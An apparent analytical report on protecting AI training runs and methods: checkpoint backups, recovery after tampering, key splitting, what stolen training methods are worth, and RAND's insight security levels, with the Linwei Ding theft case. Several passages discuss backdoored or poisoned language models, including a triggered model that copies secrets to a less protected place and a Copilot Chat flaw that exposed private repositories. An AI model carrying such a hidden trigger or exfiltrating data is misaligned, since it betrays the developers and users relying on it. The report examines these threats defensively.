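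Failures cost more on larger clusters. *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that with checkpoints every 30 minutes, each failure in the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B would have meant repeating an average of 4,096 GPU-hours. Over the 419 failures Meta reported, the repeated computing could have cost up to $15 million at Google Cloud prices.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves a checkpoint at every training step and slows training by less than 0.9 percent. It places backups on machines outside the group most likely to fail together. This protects well against faulty hardware, but an intruder who controlled the whole cluster could probably erase the backups too.

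Frequent checkpoints make it hard to control copies strictly. Storage use on the Solar Open cluster grew by about 510 TB, mostly because of checkpoints. That is enough space for almost 400 checkpoints, each containing a complete model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up only about 0.2 TB, so a thief could copy them and leave more than five sixths of the checkpoint behind. If several people had to approve every checkpoint, they would be doing so about ten times a day. It makes more sense for a developer to approve the automated process once and restrict who can change it or read its output.

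### Why tampering calls for older copies

After a ransomware attack, the developer usually needs the newest backup that the attacker didn't reach. After tampering, it needs one from before the tampering began, which may have been weeks before anyone noticed.

Suppose a 100-day training run costs $1 million a day. If ransomware encrypts the working files on day 70, the developer can return to a checkpoint at most about two hours old and repeat the lost work for less than $100,000. If the developer instead discovers on day 70 that someone altered the training code on day 40, every checkpoint since day 40 is suspect, and repeating those 30 days costs $30 million. If the developer also deletes checkpoints after two weeks, it has no clean copy left and must repeat all 70 days.

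Silent hardware faults can cause the same problem, because engineers can't be sure which checkpoints are sound until they know when the fault began. In one case that Wan and colleagues report, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to identify the GPUs that were miscalculating. The Foundation for American Innovation advises developers to plan for long dwell times (the time an intruder remains undetected).

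Poisoned training data can leave almost no clean checkpoints. If 250 poisoned documents are spread randomly through a 100-day run, the model will train on the first one within ten hours, on average. An early checkpoint might still be usable, since 100 documents were too few to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But if the developer resumes training on the same data, the model will train on the remaining poisoned documents too. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) therefore recommends backing up clean training datasets and configuration files as well as validated versions of the model.

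A developer that can test for the tampering can find the last clean checkpoint by testing the middle checkpoint, discarding the half that can't contain the answer, and repeating. For 523 checkpoints, this takes at most ten tests, or about five and a half hours of loading at 33 minutes each. This requires a reliable test, such as a known trigger, and assumes that the change persists once it appears. Without a test, the developer has to date the tampering from login records or the history of the code.

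The developer could delete most old checkpoints, keeping all those from the past two days, one a day for the rest of the past four weeks, and one a week before that. At the Solar Open checkpoint interval, a 100-day run would leave about 60 checkpoints instead of nearly 1,100, and returning to an older one would mean repeating at most one extra week of training. Early checkpoints are also less tempting to steal because the model is weaker, although some thieves would prefer a checkpoint from before post-training because it hasn't yet been trained to refuse harmful requests.

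### Write-once storage and delayed deletion

Write-once storage lets users add files but not change or delete them until a date set in advance. In the strictest versions, even an administrator can't override the date. This greatly reduces the risk that an intruder with one stolen account destroys every copy, though someone in the building could still smash the disks, and an intruder might be able to end the protection early by changing the system's clock.

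The developer can't delete the files early either. If it learns that a backup is poorly protected against theft, or contains personal data that it must erase, it may have to wait until the retention period ends. The storage can also fill up. Solar Open's checkpoints came to about 12 TB a day, so keeping each one for 90 days would take about 1,100 TB, roughly half the capacity of the cluster's storage system. An intruder with permission to write could fill the rest with files that nobody can delete, and the training job would then be unable to save its progress.

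Write-once storage also preserves any tampering that happened before the file was saved. A signature doesn't reveal that tampering if the developer signed the file after it was altered.

Delayed deletion is less strict. When someone deletes a file, the system hides it but keeps it for a set time, such as 14 days, so that others can restore it. This protects against mistakes and impulsive acts, like the deletion in Beijing, as long as the person can't also switch off the delay. The system must also keep old versions of changed files, because ransomware could overwrite files without deleting them. But deleted copies survive after staff believe they are gone, so a thief may find them unguarded.

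### Offline copies and their keys

An offline copy is a disk or tape that the developer disconnects and locks away. Remote attackers can't reach it, but someone could carry it out of the building, and limits on outbound data wouldn't stop them. A 2 TB model fits on a single disk. Offline copies are also older than online ones. If the developer makes one a week and loses every other copy, it may have to repeat a week of training, at a cost of $7 million in the example.

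Encrypting the disk guards against this, but the developer then has to protect the key from theft and loss. Suppose the key has a 1 percent yearly chance of theft and a 0.5 percent chance of loss, both independent of what happens to the disks. The table applies these assumptions to the two copies in the earlier example.

| Two backup copies | Theft of a readable copy | Loss of every copy |
|---|---|---|
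| Unencrypted | 2.0% | 0.75% |
| Encrypted with the same key | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| Encrypted with separate keys | 0.02% | 0.80% |

Encryption makes theft about 100 times less likely. But if both copies use the same key, losing it makes both unreadable, and the chance of total loss stays above about 1 percent however many copies the developer adds. Separate keys avoid most of this added risk, provided the developer doesn't store them together. Encrypting backups doesn't protect the working copy, which the developer has to decrypt to train or run the model.

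### Splitting a key

A developer can also divide a key among several people so that no one person can use it or lose it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it:

1. The developer picks a random line that passes through 7 when *x* is 0, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*.
2. It gives each person one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16).
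3. Any two people can draw the line through their points and read off the 7.
4. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can lead back to any key.

The developer can require three people by using a curve with an *x*² term instead of a line. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic based on remainders.

Suppose that five people each hold a share of a key and any three can recover it. If each share has a 5 percent chance of being lost and a 1 percent chance of being stolen each year, the chance of losing the key is 0.12 percent and the chance of a thief obtaining it is 0.001 percent. If two people each held the whole key instead, the chance of loss would be 0.25 percent and the chance of theft 2 percent. Splitting the key therefore reduces both risks, while extra copies make loss less likely but theft more likely.

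These figures again assume independence, but five colleagues may keep their shares on the same faulty model of device, or several may leave in the same dispute. Any three could also conspire to decrypt the backup. In an emergency, the developer has to bring three of them together while its training run is idle.

Splitting a key may also conflict with RAND's SL5, which bars alternative ways of retrieving keys. This rule seems to prohibit keeping a split key as a spare. It may allow a split key that is the only way to open a backup, but the developer would then lose the backup permanently if three of the five shares disappeared.

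### Rehearsing a restore

Developers have plenty of practice restoring recent checkpoints. Wan and colleagues describe a job on 1,000 GPUs that started 28 times in ten days because of faults and deliberate changes. Developers have less reason to open an old offline copy, so an unreadable tape or a missing share of a key can go unnoticed until they need the copy. NIST recommends testing backups regularly.

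A useful recovery rehearsal has to resume training, because loading the weights shows only that the weights survived. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that recovering a failed reinforcement learning job also requires the saved training state and the job's position in the data. The developer may have fewer GPUs during recovery if, for instance, investigators have isolated part of the cluster. The survey describes one system, WeChat-YATT, that can resume training on a different number of GPUs.

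Rehearsing a restore can also check for tampering. ByteDance's engineers sometimes rerun several training steps after changing their code to check that the loss curve matches the original exactly. A developer that still has trustworthy logs and the original code and data could do the same from an old backup. A mismatch would suggest a damaged file, an incomplete restore or tampering since the original run.

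Each rehearsal adds risk because it temporarily creates another readable copy and brings the key out of storage. If the developer rehearses for one day a month, that copy exists for 12 days a year. If a copy's theft risk is 1 percent a year, this adds about 0.03 percentage points, a small increase that is worth accepting to know that the backup works. The true risk could be higher if an insider knows the schedule, so the developer should guard the rehearsal machines as carefully as those it uses for training.

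## What stolen training methods are worth

A thief who takes training methods instead of a backup has no finished model, but may be able to build better ones for years. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define them, algorithmic insights must be novel, and include both the idea and the code that puts it into practice. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and computing power, as well as public knowledge that a company has not built into software of its own. There are three kinds:

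- *Training methods* change how developers design a model, prepare its data and train it. One example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.
- *Post-training methods* make a trained model more useful, usually at low cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers.
- *Inference methods* make a finished model cheaper, faster or better in use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a large one checks it.

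Six properties affect how easily a method leaks and how much a thief gains from it.

| Property | What makes theft easier or more rewarding |
|---|---|
| Size | The method fits in a few lines, not tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Many employees need it for their work |
| Medium | It exists in many forms, such as code, slides and memories |
| Observability | Outsiders can infer it from how the product behaves |
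| Transferability | It works on other models, chips and tasks |
| Shelf life | Rivals will not soon find it themselves or replace it with something better |

Valuable methods can be just as hard to protect as less valuable ones. The central idea of the transformer, for example, is short enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

### A model now or better models later

Stolen weights are useful immediately but become outdated quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If better methods also make training almost three times as efficient each year, the newest models would be trained with about 14 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it) as a model stolen a year earlier.

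A stolen method produces nothing until someone trains or runs a model with it, but it can then improve that model and every later one. A rival that had learned of RLHF before its publication could have made each language model it trained more useful.

If a large developer already has the chips, data and engineers to train frontier models, stolen training methods can make stolen weights unnecessary for it or for a state that supports it. A criminal group that can afford to run a model but not to train one would still need the weights, as would anyone who needs the model immediately.

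Stolen weights could replace stolen methods if the model can do AI research well and the thief has enough computing power to run it, because the thief could then use it to develop new methods. A thief may not have to choose between the two, since Banerjee suspects that anyone able to steal a developer's weights has probably taken many of its methods already.

### From saved computing power to months

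Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. After *t* months at that rate, the requirement is 2^(−*t*/8) of what it was. A method that cuts the requirement by a factor of *g* is therefore worth

8 × log₂(*g*) months

of average progress.

| Factor saved | Months of progress |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 |
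| 10 | 27 |
| 100 | 53 |

A rival with a tenth of a developer's computing power would need training methods about 27 months ahead of the developer's to catch up. Stealing the developer's methods would at most give the rival equally good methods, so it would still be behind because it has less computing power.

If the rival's methods are also two years behind, they are one eighth as efficient, and its effective compute is one eightieth of the developer's. With effective compute growing 14-fold a year, the rival is about 20 months behind. Stealing all the developer's current methods would cut that gap to about 10 months.

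The formula gives the size of an advantage, not how long it lasts. A method that saves a factor of four is worth 16 months of progress, but if the rival would have found it within six months anyway, stealing it gives the rival that advantage for six months at most.

Adding up the months for several methods also overstates their value, because their gains overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the gains from several improvements separately. Multiplying these gains gave a predicted saving of 21.7-fold, but the actual saving from using all the improvements together was 7.9-fold. By the formula, the actual saving equals 24 months of progress instead of the predicted 36.

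### How fast methods improve

The eight-month figure comes from Ho and colleagues' comparison of 231 language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives it as 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3. A tenfold saving could therefore be worth between 15 and 48 months.

Newer estimates differ even more, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed progress over the same period from experiments on individual methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate for the whole training process. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess that includes post-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced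 AI, measures how quickly the compute needed to match a level that some model has already reached falls.

| Estimate | Yearly saving in training compute | Months of progress in a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 37 |
| Ho and colleagues, as given by Tadepalli | 2.7-fold | 28 |
| Whole training process, cited by Cunningham and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 22 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (80 percent interval: 2 to 50) | 12 (7 to 40) |
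| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 |

A given saving is worth fewer months when methods improve faster. MIRI's estimate is the least certain, because it depends on subjective weights for different levels of capability. The yearly gain also depends on the task. According to *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, it is usually 2.5- to 3.5-fold on tests of general knowledge and language prediction, but appears to exceed tenfold in mathematics and coding.

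Statistical estimates have another weakness when applied to theft. Epoch AI's post acknowledges that an earlier paper by the same author assumed all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which would mean no developer could gain by stealing another's methods.

Falling prices overstate how much methods have improved. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, but attributes only about a threefold annual drop to better methods. Tadepalli puts the contribution of cheaper hardware at about 1.3-fold. Prices also fall because companies compete and developers spend more on training to make their models cheaper to run. Someone who steals a method gets none of these other savings.

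### The DeepSeek case

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a common example of good methods making up for a shortage of computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that its V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American models on several benchmarks, although DeepSeek used an order of magnitude less computing power and money to train them. But that comparison combines the effects of DeepSeek's own engineering with those of distillation, and it leaves out much of the company's spending.

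V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. DeepSeek also adopted a different version of the attention mechanism. Both choices probably helped, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate from earlier research that mixture-of-experts designs give only about a twofold gain. Epoch AI doubts that design changes alone can explain the largest efficiency gains and attributes much of the improvement across the field to better data.

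Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also credit distillation from reasoning models, though they don't specify whose. Distillation makes a student model look cheap because the student's budget leaves out the cost of training its teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. DeepSeek paid for the teacher elsewhere in its budget if it distilled its own models, but a competitor paid for it if DeepSeek distilled that competitor's models.

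DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million for V3 covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because servers last for many training runs and also run models for customers. Still, a rival with $5.6 million could not have repeated the work.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated that DeepSeek used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers. This advantage was the smallest among the ten major developers they studied and was not statistically significant. They excluded reasoning models, so the result doesn't cover DeepSeek's R1.

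DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that a company with skilled staff and a lot of hardware can get close to the frontier, but weak evidence that methods alone, stolen or not, would let a poorly equipped company do the same.

### Gains that need scale

A stolen method may be worth little to someone who trains small models. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. In their experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They estimate that at the scale of 2023 models, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 352.

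That switch and a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data account for 88 percent of the progress they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. However, their largest model had only 29 million parameters, and the 2023 estimate extrapolates to about 100,000 times as much computing as their LSTM experiments. They also ran no experiments on better data or post-training.

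If they are right, a small criminal group has little reason to steal training methods, but a large developer may have more reason to. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the biggest past advances took large amounts of computing power to develop and validate. A thief who learns which methods worked at scale avoids much of that expense.

The saving could be large. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A thief could not skip all the experiments, since methods need adjusting to new data and hardware. But even a list of failed experiments would save money, so experiment records are worth stealing as well as destroying.

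### Tacit knowledge and independent discovery

Another objection is that a written method leaves out much of what engineers know. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up transformers with SGD, an older optimizer, when training on more than 128 examples at a time. Other researchers nearly matched a newer optimizer's results with SGD once they found the right settings. A thief with only a general description of a method could have the same trouble getting it to work.

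Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same company. After allowing for developer, release period and computing power, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used computing power 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. Access to a company's know-how evidently does not guarantee an efficient model. But some of the models had specialised purposes, so the spread doesn't measure tacit knowledge directly.

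The objection is strongest when someone steals a slide deck, weaker when they take the complete code and settings, and weaker still when a rival recruits the engineer who wrote them.

Rivals may also discover a method for themselves. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months. Observability was high in this case because the release of o1 had shown that the approach worked. A training trick that leaves no trace in the product could stay secret for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that some methods give an advantage for weeks and others for years, but they have no data on how common each is.

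### What published research already spreads

Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed past progress and found that two advances, both public, accounted for most of it. Outside researchers can only test methods they know about, so they will naturally find that published methods mattered most. The finding is therefore weak evidence that secret methods would be worth little to a thief.

The essay *Situational Awareness* argued in 2024 that leading American developers had stopped publishing their advances. It predicted that their secrets could be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power. At the rate of progress the essay assumed, methods take two to four years to improve that much.

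Later evidence only partly supports this. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to computing power, which grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best models at the start and end of their study. Methods that spread across the whole industry reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.5. Among smaller models, however, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, and they conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. Their data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, so the study can't show how much today's secrets are worth.

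Some of the differences between developers may come from data instead of methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in data with improvements in models from 2019 to 2025 and found that data contributed more, though they call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less. If data is the main advantage, limits on outbound traffic could help protect it, because a dataset of 10 trillion tokens takes up about 40 TB, 20 times as much as the weights of a trillion-parameter model. But the code that selects good pages from the public web is small, and a thief could use it to rebuild much of the dataset.

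### Whether wider diffusion is harmful

People disagree about whether the spread of training methods is bad for society, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no side. One concern is misuse, because post-training and inference methods are often cheap enough for a small group to apply to a public model. Cheaper training would also bring dangerous capabilities within reach sooner. If a dangerous model costs $100 million to train today, and costs halve every eight months, training it will cost $1 million in 53 months. A leaked method that cuts the cost by a further factor of four would shorten this to 37 months, provided it works at that scale.

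*Situational Awareness* focuses more on competition between states. It argues that a country with a lead of one or two years would have time to work on safety, while a country with a lead of one or two months would have to race. This assumes that the leader would use the extra time for safety.

Mertens and colleagues point out that efficient methods lower prices and give more people access to existing capabilities, though they acknowledge the risk of misuse. Some methods also make models behave better. RLHF, for example, helps models follow users' intentions, so its spread benefited safety as well as competitors. A technique that improves medical reasoning is a much better candidate for sharing than one that makes weapons easier to develop.

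Most arguments for diffusion, however, support publication and not theft. A state that steals a method will probably keep it secret, so outside researchers can't check it, smaller companies can't use it, and the public gets few of the benefits of open research. So someone can want developers to publish more and also want them to prevent theft.

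## How training methods leak and what protects them

A training method is hard to keep secret because it exists in several places at once and takes little time to pass on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's weight-theft framework to work out how methods leak, with the help of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely in their own time. RAND published the report in July 2026. It lists 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five classes of attacker as RAND's security levels for weights.

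### Six routes missing from the weight inventory

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mark six of the 44 vectors as new. Most of the six work well for stealing a training method that is short enough to fit on a whiteboard, but they would be nearly useless for stealing weights, because a trillion numbers are too many to photograph on a screen.

| New vector | What happens | RAND's evidence |
|---|---|---|
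| Poisoning that stages methods for removal | A poisoned model copies secrets to a less secure place when a trigger appears | *Sleeper Agents*, which demonstrated hidden triggers but no theft |
| Former employees | People leave with files or knowledge | A 2025 US indictment of an engineer |
| Elicitation | Someone steers a friendly conversation towards secrets | A US government training document, but no case |
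| External surveillance | Someone watches or listens from outside the building | US drug agents read labels in a flat across the street in 1980 |
| Internal surveillance | Someone hides a microphone or camera inside | A Soviet bug in the US embassy in Moscow, found in 1952 |
| Shoulder surfing | Someone looks at another person's screen | Testers at 46 companies succeeded in 91 percent of attempts |

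These examples show that the techniques work. But they are weak evidence of how often anyone uses them against AI developers, because only the indictment involves a theft from an AI developer.

RAND describes the other 38 vectors as inherited from its weight inventory, which also had 38, but the two sets match less closely than that suggests. The category for unusual access to data or networks has grown from three vectors to nine, although RAND marks only two of the nine as new. The four categories that cover ordinary hacking have shrunk from 15 vectors to ten. The six new vectors therefore account for only part of the shift in focus from computers towards rooms, screens and conversations.

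### Why amateurs can succeed

The experts judged that every class of attacker, including an amateur with $1,000, could feasibly use exposed passwords and keys, badly configured systems, social engineering (tricking staff into helping), compromised software packages and former employees.

Most of these attacks take little skill because they exploit a mistake the victim has already made. RAND reports, for example, that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub contain an unprotected secret such as a password. At that rate, a project with 1,000 changes has a 99.6 percent chance of containing at least one secret, and an attacker who can read the code only has to search for it. Former employees need no technical skill because they already know the method, and some may not realise that what they know is proprietary.

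Tampering with hardware takes physical access or contacts in manufacturing, so the experts considered it much harder for the two weakest classes of attacker.

Workshop participants consistently named human intelligence operations, such as bribery, seduction and elicitation, as the most serious threat. Three of the 20 experts specialised in such attacks and only one in AI research, so the mix of participants may have influenced the ranking. The ranking is still plausible, because a firewall can't stop someone from revealing a method they remember.

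Readers can't check the individual ratings, because the appendix that RAND cites for the full scores is about dividing information into compartments. RAND also describes the scoring in two ways. According to one chapter, experts rated each vector from 1 to 5. According to another, they answered yes or no, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. If the second description is right, a high score means that most experts thought an attack was possible, not that it would usually work. In RAND's weight inventory, by contrast, each score stood for a range of probabilities.

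### One training recipe and its hiding places

Suppose a developer has found a training recipe, a combination of techniques and settings that greatly reduces the computing power needed to train a model. The recipe soon exists in many forms, each open to a different attack.

| Where the recipe is | An attack that fits | A defence and the level where it first appears |
|---|---|---|
| Shared code | Stealing an engineer's password | Access limited by role (ISL2) |
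| A laptop | Taking it from a hotel room | Disk encryption (ISL2) |
| Documents and slides | Finding a forgotten draft | Sensitivity labels and tracked copies (ISL3) |
| Chat messages | Tricking one member of a large channel | Sharing only with teams that need it (ISL2) |
| Screens and whiteboards | Looking through a window | Covered windows and cleared desks (ISL3) |
| Conversations | Hiding a microphone in a meeting room | Soundproof rooms (ISL4) |
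| Memory | Befriending, bribing or hiring someone who knows it | Security training (ISL2) |
| An AI coding assistant | Asking it about code the user isn't allowed to open | Limits on using secret methods as training data (ISL2) |

Closing one route can leave most of the risk in place. Suppose each of these eight places has an independent 4 percent chance of leaking the recipe in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then 28 percent. Making one place perfectly secure reduces that to 25 percent, while halving the risk in all eight reduces it to 15 percent. RAND therefore defines a broad set of protections for each class of attacker rather than matching particular defences to particular kinds of method.

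AI assistants have recently become another way for training methods to leak. An assistant that can search a company's whole code base has wider access than most employees, and its suggestions may reveal code from projects the user can't open. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat that let an attacker extract source code and passwords from other people's private repositories.

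A poisoned assistant could be worse, because it could copy secrets to a less protected place for an accomplice to collect. Security staff at frontier companies told RAND they worry about this, although RAND cites no demonstration of the complete attack. Checks on training data, which defend against tampering, would also help protect secrets from this attack.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer. By then Ding had discussed becoming chief technology officer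 of one Chinese start-up and had founded another.

Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the material in the case described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models, and included chip blueprints. It was not a finished model, and much of it may also fall outside RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight. That definition excludes computing power but includes know-how for running AI systems efficiently, so the software documents fit it better than the blueprints do.

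In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria upheld the trade-secret convictions, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

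In October, the US State Department sanctioned Ding's company, as well as the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities linked to it. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) says the theft was apparently intended to benefit Chinese firms. The sanctions don't restore the espionage convictions, although China Money Network still describes Ding as convicted of espionage.

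The trial established that Ding stole trade secrets, but the published accounts do not show that anyone used them to build a data centre or train a model. Prosecutors relied partly on what Ding had told potential investors, including his claim that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. That claim is good evidence of his motive, but poor evidence that he could have built one.

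The ruling called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but the uploads went on for about 11 months. If each of the 2,000 pages held 4 KB of text, they came to about 8 MB, which would take under 12 minutes to upload at a limit of 1 GB a day. Diagrams would take longer, but the limit would still hardly have delayed Ding, though it delays weight theft for years.

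RAND illustrates the risk from former employees with an indictment that appears to be Ding's. But Ding took the files while still working at Google, so exit procedures alone would have come too late. Two ISL3 measures fit the case better: labelling sensitive files so that the operating system can stop people from copying them to unapproved cloud storage, and monitoring staff for unusual behaviour.

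### Distillation takes answers, not methods

Distillation requires no break-in, because a rival needs only a model's answers. The rival trains its own model to imitate them, without obtaining the original's weights, code or training recipe.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage considers distillation hard to prevent without making a product less useful. At ISL2, RAND asks developers to keep details of their methods out of public outputs and error messages. This protects the methods but doesn't stop distillation, because anyone who wants to train a model on the product's answers can still get them as a customer.

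Distillation is also hard to prove from the outside. Brundage had seen no conclusive evidence that DeepSeek trained its R1 model partly on the outputs of OpenAI's o1. If it did, that was not enough to match OpenAI's best models, which still outperformed R1 on various benchmarks.

Some attacks use queries to learn about the model itself. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary access to OpenAI's service to recover its models' embedding matrices (tables of numbers that represent tokens). It also cites a 2025 survey of attacks that extract details of a model's architecture. An architecture can be a valuable method, so these attacks come closer to stealing know-how than distillation does. RAND's experts on weight theft disagreed widely about how far such attacks could go.

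### The five insight security levels

The insight levels supplement RAND's levels for weights. A developer may choose a lower level for methods than for weights, such as ISL2 with SL4. A higher level for methods than for weights makes less sense, because someone who steals the weights can learn some of the methods that produced them.

| Level | Main additions | Who can see a secret method | Change to daily work |
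|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring of devices and networks | Any employee | Very little |
| ISL2 | Access by role, encrypted devices, exit procedures | Teams that need it | Asking before sharing |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, labelled files, monitoring of staff behaviour | People on a compartment's list | No personal devices or USB drives |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys, isolated networks, shielded rooms | Approved people, in pairs or teams for the most sensitive methods | Travel approval and searches on leaving |
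| ISL5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | Cleared staff who work in only one compartment | No remote work and possibly living on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already meet ISL1 and ISL2, which mostly consist of good general security. At ISL2, staff also learn how spies approach people, and anyone who reports a security problem is protected from reprisals.

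Researchers would start to notice the restrictions at ISL3. They would have to use company devices for secret work, and software could block screenshots or copying to other programs. Administrators would get special access only for a specific task and a limited time. Engineers would need approval for outside software packages and would have to lock away printed notes when they left their desks. RAND compares these measures with what defence contractors and other regulated businesses already do.

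ISL4 restricts how people work and some of what they do outside work. Staff must leave phones and watches outside certain rooms, and those with access to the most sensitive methods must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. They need approval for foreign travel and can work remotely only from a few approved offices. Security staff review papers and social media posts that might reveal secrets. Developers can't use AI coding assistants that send data to an outside vendor, although a company that makes its own assistant could run it on its internal network.

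At ISL5, people may discuss the most sensitive methods only inside buildings approved to the US standard for handling intelligence secrets. RAND also suggests restricting these methods to people who hold a single country's security clearance. Brundage argues that requiring clearances for everyone at a frontier American company isn't viable because so many essential employees are not US citizens. RAND's suggestion covers only particular methods, but the employees who invented those methods may not be US citizens either.

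ISL5 facilities can take years to build and accredit, and some measures may need government help. A rival could discover a typical method independently in that time. Such facilities therefore make sense only for a company that expects to keep producing valuable secrets.

### One request at every level

RAND illustrates the compartments with a researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data. With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher downloads it to a laptop. At each level, the same request goes differently:

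- **ISL1:** The researcher opens the training team's files and reads the recipe. The company has a record of this, but a thief with any employee's password could do the same.
- **ISL2:** The researcher's manager asks the training team, which sends a summary of how the data affects efficiency.
- **ISL3:** Each team's compartment has a code name. A member of the training compartment writes the summary, and the system logs the transfer and raises an alert because these compartments have never exchanged information before.
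- **ISL4:** Two people must approve the summary. The researcher's copy contains a unique mark, and the operating system also restricts any new document based on it.
- **ISL5:** The researcher doesn't know who works on the recipe. The request goes through an administrator, two people write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to the other building on a disk.

In this example, the recipe stays within the team from ISL2 upward. The higher levels make the rule harder to break and leaks easier to trace. Sending summaries is therefore probably the best first step for a company that currently shares everything, since it needs no new building or software. But it relies on managers' judgement, and a summary may leave out the detail that would have answered the researcher's next question.

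Compartments protect a company's whole collection of methods better than they protect any single one. Suppose a spy agency has a 50 percent chance of getting into each of five compartments, independently of the others. Its chance of getting into all five is about 3 percent. But if it wants only one recipe and can tell which compartment holds it, its chance is still 50 percent. Code names help partly by making the right compartment harder to identify.

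### What secrecy does to integrity and availability

Like RAND's report on weights, the 2026 report is about confidentiality. It covers integrity and availability only where they overlap with keeping methods secret. A developer at ISL4 therefore can't assume it is equally well protected against someone who alters a recipe or deletes experiment records.

Some of the measures help against tampering. ISL3 includes approved versions of software packages, and ISL4 adds reproducible builds and security logs on media that nobody can overwrite. Other measures make recovery harder. At ISL4, working copies of secret data expire automatically, so a developer that lost the central copy would have fewer others to restore from.

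ISL4 also includes canary traps, which are slightly different versions of a secret that the developer gives to different people. If one version leaks, the developer can tell whose copy it was. RAND suggests making small changes to training recipes or settings. A researcher who unknowingly used an altered recipe could waste computing power or draw a false conclusion, so the developer would have to choose harmless changes and keep a reliable original. Two colleagues who compared their copies could also discover the trap.

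Compartments leave fewer people to notice sabotage or mistakes. If each reader of a piece of training code has an independent 10 percent chance of spotting a harmful change, 30 readers have a 96 percent chance of catching it, but three readers have only a 27 percent chance. A developer could give a few independent reviewers access to several compartments, but each reviewer would then be a more valuable target for a spy. ISL5 rules out such broad access for the most sensitive compartments by limiting each person to one compartment or a closely related set.

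### What the experts disagreed about

The experts broadly agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, on the need for compartments and on the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical security. Some with a background in cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were necessary or worth the money, while most with a background in intelligence considered them essential for defending against states.

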